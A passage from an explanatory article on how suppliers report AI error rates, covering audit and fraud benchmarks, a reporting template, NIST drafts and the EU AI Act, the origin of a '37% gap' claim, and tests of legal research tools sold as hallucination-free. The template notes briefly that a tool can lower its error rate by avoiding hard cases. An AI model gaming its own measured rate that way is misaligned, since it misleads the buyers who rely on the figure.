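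In an earlier study, *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 financial tables along with synthetic transaction records. Both models flagged every table that contained a single error and none of the error-free tables. The transaction records may explain much of the difference from Panda's results, because they let the models check the figures against data outside the statements.

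Noticing an error is only part of an audit. Wang and colleagues also asked the models to identify the error, explain how to fix it, cite the relevant accounting standard, and correct the table. GPT-3.5 completed all five stages for 2.5% of the tables with one error, and GPT-4 for 4.1%. These are old models and the researchers' criteria were strict, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but they show how much a reported error rate can depend on which stages the test includes.

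### Statements that add up but mislead

Finding one changed number is easier than finding fraud, because a competent fraudster changes the other numbers to match. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on American enforcement cases involving 84 companies. In the first task, models saw a company's original figures, its corrected figures and management's explanation for a change in performance, and judged whether the explanation was misleading. The models were right in 97% to 100% of 34 cases. In the second task, they judged 294 passages from company reports, and the best model was right on only 24.5% of them.

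Every case in both tasks was misleading, so a model that always answered "misleading" would have scored 100%, and the benchmark can't measure false alarms. The first task was also easier because the corrected figures suggested that something had been wrong. In the second, the models saw only the passage, which might be misleading because of something it left out. A human auditor would also find that hard to judge without other documents.

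In the third task, models had to sort descriptions of misconduct into five types of fraud. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate, at 52.2%. Always choosing the most common type would have scored 37%, since that type accounted for 110 of the 295 cases.

GPT-5.5 made opposite kinds of mistakes on the two benchmarks. It flagged every clean statement in Panda's test, but missed 96% of the misleading passages in the second task of Liu and colleagues' benchmark. An audit firm therefore can't describe a model as generally too suspicious or too trusting, and has to measure both kinds of error for each use. Liu and colleagues would need to add honest passages to their benchmark to measure how often a model wrongly flags them as misleading.

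## Reporting an error rate

The supplier's brochure describes the invoice tool as "98% accurate". That is true on the benchmark, where the tool made 10 errors on 500 invoices, but a buyer can't tell from this figure what the supplier tested or how the tool performs in live use. A report that includes this information takes about a page.

### A reporting template

The supplier should already have most of the information needed to fill in this template. For anything it never measured, it should keep the line and write "not measured".

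| Line | What to state | Why a buyer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| System version and settings | Product version, underlying model, threshold, instructions, number of runs | A new model or threshold can change the error rate while the product keeps its name |
| Intended use | The decision the output feeds into, and who makes it | A rate for approving invoices says little about summarising contracts |
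| Source and dates of cases | Where the cases came from, how the supplier chose them, and when | The buyer can judge whether they resemble her own and whether the model may have trained on them |
| Exclusions | How many cases the supplier dropped, why, and whether it had seen the outputs | If it dropped 12 unreadable scans that the tool would have got wrong, the rate was really 4.3% (22 of 512) |
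| Unit of analysis | Field, invoice, document or patient | An error rate of 2% per field can mean 33% per invoice |
| Error definition | What counts as wrong, including partly right answers | Counting wrong reasons for correct holds raised the tool's rate from 2% to 5% |
| Judges and their agreement | Who judged, what they could see, how often they agreed and who settled disputes | In Fox and colleagues' study of AI scribes, a more lenient instruction to one AI judge raised the share of faulty notes from 28% to 97% |
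| Counts | Errors and cases, with misses and false alarms separate | Both 1 error in 50 and 200 in 10,000 are 2%, but their 95% intervals are 0.4% to 10.5% and 1.7% to 2.3% |
| Interval and method | The range, the formula and any allowance for related cases | Ignoring shared suppliers makes the tool's interval only a little over half as wide |
| Kind of case and severity | A count for each kind of case and each grade of harm | The buyer can reweight the results to match her own work |
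| Abstentions | How often the system declined to answer, and how the supplier counted those cases | A tool can lower its error rate by avoiding hard cases |
| Human involvement | Whether the rate is for the tool alone or for people using it | People may correct the tool's errors or add their own |
| Live results | Period, number checked, how the supplier or customer chose them, and the error rate | A benchmark can't show how the tool handles later changes in the work |
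| Funding and conflicts | Who paid for the test, who built it and who judged it | A supplier that makes all the choices can make many of them in its own favour |

Even very good agreement between judges can leave the error rate in doubt. Suppose the two accountants who wrote the answer key agreed on 485 of the 500 invoices (97%), with a kappa of 0.94. They disagreed on the other 15, which is more than the 10 errors the tool made. If the third accountant had settled every dispute the other way, the supplier might have counted as many as 25 errors, or 5%.

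How low an error rate must be depends partly on how much a person is involved. Princeton University's comment to NIST argues that a system with 90% accuracy may be suitable for helping a person but not for acting alone, and that reports should state the intended use. It also calls for reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity, because an average counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database equally. When the Princeton team tested AI customer service agents, it needed full conversation records, not just accuracy scores, to find that the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

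### The full claim for the invoice tool

This is the brochure's claim rewritten for the version of the benchmark with 400 electronic invoices and 100 scanned ones. A few details, such as the dates, are new.

> Version 3 of the tool, at its default threshold, approves or holds supplier invoices and cannot abstain. The benchmark measured the tool alone, with one run per invoice. The supplier chose 500 invoices from January to June 2025, 20 from each of 25 suppliers, and deliberately made half of them bad. Before the test, it dropped 12 scans that nobody could read. Each invoice is one case, and an error is approving a bad invoice or holding a good one. A wrong reason for a correct hold does not count. Two accountants decided the right answers without seeing the tool's output. They agreed on 485 invoices (kappa 0.94), and a third accountant settled the rest. The tool made 10 errors in 500 (2%),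 with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 5.4%, using the Wilson formula and assuming a correlation of 0.1 between invoices from the same supplier. It approved 5 of 250 bad invoices, one of them a fake, and held 5 of 250 good ones. It made 2 errors on 400 electronic invoices and 8 on 100 scanned ones. The benchmark had no handwritten invoices, which are 10% of this customer's live work. In the first full month of live use, the customer's accountants checked 400 of 40,000 decisions, drawn at random from low-confidence and high-confidence groups. The tool's weighted error rate before clerks reviewed the held invoices was 5.6%, with a 95% range of 4.2% to 8.3%. Nobody has measured the rate after review. The supplier built the benchmark and paid its judges, and the customer paid for the live check.

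The live rate of 5.6% is just above the top of the benchmark interval, but the two results don't contradict each other because the interval doesn't account for a different mix of invoices. Reweighting the benchmark results to the company's own mix gave a range of 4.2% to 14.2%, which includes the live rate.

In a brochure, the supplier can summarize this in three sentences and link to the full version: "Version 3 made 10 errors on 500 test invoices. In one customer's first month it made errors on about 5.6% of live invoices. We have not tested handwriting." If the supplier quotes only one percentage, the live error rate is more useful to a buyer, although it comes from one customer and one month.

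### What existing standards require

Medicine has the most detailed reporting rules. STARD-AI (2025) covers studies that compare an AI test with a reference diagnosis. It builds on an older checklist that requires a full table of correct and incorrect results, with confidence intervals. TRIPOD-LLM (2025) covers language models in health care and requires researchers to identify the exact model and explain how people judged its output. Neither guideline requires results from live use.

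Two other guidelines apply to studies in which clinicians use the system. DECIDE-AI (2022) is for early, small-scale trials in clinics, and covers user behavior as well as errors and malfunctions. CONSORT-AI (2020) is for randomized trials. It requires researchers to state the system's version, describe how people and the system worked together, and report any analysis of the system's errors. All four guidelines are voluntary. A medical journal can make one a condition of publication, but that doesn't affect a company that sells software without publishing a study.

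Outside medicine, the most relevant US document is still a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. NIST's announcements in early December 2026 did not include a final version. The draft covers setting objectives, running a benchmark, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Princeton University, its reporting practices include measuring uncertainty, considering whether to publish results for individual test items, and qualifying claims. The draft lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. These practices match several lines of the template, but the draft is about automated benchmarks, so it doesn't cover how a supplier should report live errors.

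A second draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), has a wider scope. It presents a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The method is meant to assess real-world impact and outcomes, but the organisation chooses what to measure, so two suppliers could both follow it and publish error rates that can't be compared. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026.

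A third document is *Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and Kenya. Singapore's AI safety institute hosts it, and the UK AI Security Institute announced its completion in July in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). *Best Practice* tells outside evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, test under conditions close to real use, record every change they make to the test and its effect, and compare automated scoring with human judgements on a representative sample. It explicitly leaves out how to interpret results, and the problem with "98% accurate" is one of interpretation.

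| Document | Covers | Binding? | Live results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Studies of diagnostic accuracy | No | Not required |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Studies of language models in health care | No | Not required |
| DECIDE-AI | Early clinical use | No | Yes |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomized trials | No | Yes, from the trial |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Automated benchmarks | No | Not required |
| NIST TEVV-Athlon (draft) | Assessments that an organisation designs for itself | No | Intended, but the organisation chooses the measures |
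| Best practice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Automated tests by outside evaluators | No | Not required |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Yes, once the rules apply | The provider must collect them but need not publish them |

Only the EU AI Act is binding. Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy. Reporting only "98%" would therefore not be enough if the provider knew that scanned invoices caused most of the errors. The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy, require an interval, or prescribe a formula for one.

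Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turns duties like these into a list of typical gaps. The list includes testing only under laboratory conditions and having no live monitoring, so a company with an excellent benchmark result can still fail on both. It also includes having no fixed pass mark, and "better than baseline" doesn't count as one because a baseline can be very poor.

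The dates when these duties take effect are less settled than their wording. The Act as passed in 2024 applied them from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. Buyers should ask suppliers which date they are working to.

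The Act probably doesn't help the finance director anyway, because approving invoices is not on its list of high-risk uses. The FRC's guidance for audit firms doesn't set a maximum error rate either. If she wants the template filled in, she has to require that in the contract.

### The "37% gap" between laboratory and deployment

Many articles say AI agents perform 37% worse in real use than in the laboratory. Firstsource's *The benchmark is the demo. Production is the test*, a blog post from an outsourcing company, calls this the "central finding" of a November 2025 paper and says the paper drew on performance data from live deployments. The AI Accelerator Institute also writes that the research "found" the gap.

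*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) proposes scoring business agents on cost, speed, effectiveness, compliance and reliability, a framework it calls CLEAR. Mehta attributes the 37% figure to research at Amazon Web Services, cited as "Liu et al. 2024", and did not measure it himself.

The AWS paper *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Shu, Das and colleagues, 2024) compared one AI agent with a team of agents led by a supervisor. Both were tested on 30 invented scenarios in each of three fields, not in a deployment. One language model played the user, another made up the results of each tool the agents called, and a third judged whether the agents had met the goals.

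| Field | Team of agents succeeded | Single agent succeeded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Mortgages | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Software development | 90% | 53% | 37 points |

The only 37% in the AWS paper is the last and largest of the three differences, which is how much better a team of agents did than a single agent in simulated software projects. The evidence for even that difference is thin, because with 30 scenarios the 95% intervals are 74% to 97% for the team and 36% to 70% for the single agent. In his summary of the paper, Mehta gives the single agent's success rate as 53% to 60%, leaving out the 80% on mortgages, and says the paper also documented a 37% gap "from lab to production". He may have mistaken the difference between the team and the single agent for that gap.

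Mehta ran his own tests of six agents on 300 business tasks, and their success rates ranged from 69% to 74%. He then ran 60 of the tasks ten times each and estimated that the agents would succeed eight times in a row 52% to 73% of the time. For one agent, the estimate was 72.8%, higher than its 70.3% success rate on a single run. An agent can't have a higher rate for eight successes in a row than for one success on the same tasks, so the two rates must describe different sets of tasks or contain a mistake.

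The paper's abstract also reports that the five-part score predicts "production success" with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.41 for effectiveness alone. "Production success" here means ratings from fifteen people who manage AI deployments, who each looked at results from 40 tasks and rated how ready the agents seemed. Nobody put the agents into production, so the ratings are opinions, not deployment results. They are still useful evidence of what such managers value, which was mostly reliability.

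The template's line on live results would have been empty. The phrase "a 37% gap" could also mean either a relative difference or a difference in percentage points. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time in the laboratory, a relative fall of 37% would leave it at about 57%, and a fall of 37 points would leave it at 53%. Gaps between testing and live use do exist, but their size depends on the system and the work, so no single percentage could describe them all.

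### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

The best-known independent test of a supplier's accuracy claim covered AI tools for legal research. Legal publishers began selling these tools, which search a database of cases and statutes before answering, in 2023 and 2024. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and other suppliers made similar promises. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put just over 200 legal questions to these tools and to GPT-4. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it.

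| System | Accurate | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 43% |

The remaining answers were refusals or incomplete. All three legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, so searching a database first seemed to help. But none was close to free of hallucinations.

LexisNexis and the researchers defined an error differently. LexisNexis could have kept its promise about linked citations even when the answer was wrong, because a link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the answer. A lawyer reading the advertisement would probably not have noticed the difference.

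Abstentions also affect comparisons between tools. Lexis+ AI and Practical Law had the same hallucination rate, but Practical Law failed to give a complete answer more than 60% of the time. Among complete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's were hallucinated, compared with almost half of Practical Law's.

These error rates are for test questions, not live use. Some of the questions had false premises or other known traps, which may be much rarer in a law office. With about 200 questions, the sampling interval for a rate of 17% is also wide, at roughly 12% to 23%. The suppliers have since changed their products, and the underlying models are now several generations newer.

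A later test suggests that such tools can now compete with lawyers. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published a comparison of three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and human lawyers on about 200 questions. The AI systems scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The scores combine accuracy with the quality of the sources and the suitability of the answer for a client, so a score of 78% doesn't mean an error rate of 22%. The test didn't include Lexis+ AI or Westlaw, so it doesn't show whether their hallucination rates have fallen.

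### Suppliers' case against full disclosure

Suppliers have some good reasons not to publish everything. A benchmark made from real invoices contains bank details and prices that customers gave in confidence. A fraudster who saw a list of the tool's weak spots would learn to send scans instead of electronic invoices. Publishing the test cases would also let other developers train on them, and the supplier could then no longer trust its own benchmark.

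Testing also takes a lot of work. If two accountants each review 500 invoices at ten minutes per invoice, preparing the answer key takes 167 hours, or about a month's work for one person. A small supplier that updates its product every few weeks can't repeat that for each update. An honest supplier may also lose business by reporting a live error rate of 5.6% when a rival advertises 2% from an easy benchmark.

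These are strong objections to publishing the invoices, but they carry little weight against filling in the template, because none of its 14 lines requires the supplier to reveal an invoice. Stating that the tool made 10 errors in 500, or that nobody tested handwriting, puts almost no burden on the supplier. The supplier can share sensitive settings, such as the exact threshold, with buyers under a confidentiality agreement.

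Buyers can learn more from a file of anonymous results with one row per invoice. Each row would contain a code for the supplier, the kind of invoice, the right decision and the tool's decision. The director could then calculate an interval for the error rate that allows for some invoices sharing a supplier, and reweight the errors to match her own mix of invoices. If a rival supplied results on the same invoices, she could compare the two tools invoice by invoice. She still couldn't check the answer key or see whether the scans looked like hers, so she would need a few sample invoices or someone she trusted who had read the whole set.

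Sealed tests, such as those in NIST's AITE programme, partly remedy leakage. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping the questions or the answers private. A supplier can also publish a small sample and keep the rest secret, as the Remote Labor Index did.

An independent evaluator can examine material that the public can't. According to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, but the problem of getting useful results from that access remains. An evaluator measuring an error rate should at least be able to choose the cases and publish an unfavourable result. The report should state who paid for the work and whether the supplier could veto any of it.

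Access can also make a test fairer to the supplier. The first version of the legal study covered Practical Law but not Westlaw's research tool, because Thomson Reuters, which owns both, had not given the researchers access to it. The company objected that Practical Law was the wrong product to test for legal research, and later gave the researchers access to Westlaw's tool, which had a higher hallucination rate.

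Most of the 167 hours go into writing the answer key, which the supplier can reuse. It can rerun the old invoices on each update with almost no extra work, replace some of them every few months, and save the full report for major versions. The customer can contribute the live results, since she needs a monthly audit sample for her own purposes.

The director should check that she is allowed to share those results. Some software licences contain a DeWitt clause, which forbids customers from publishing performance tests without the supplier's permission. If the invoice tool's contract has one, she should ask the supplier to remove it before she signs.
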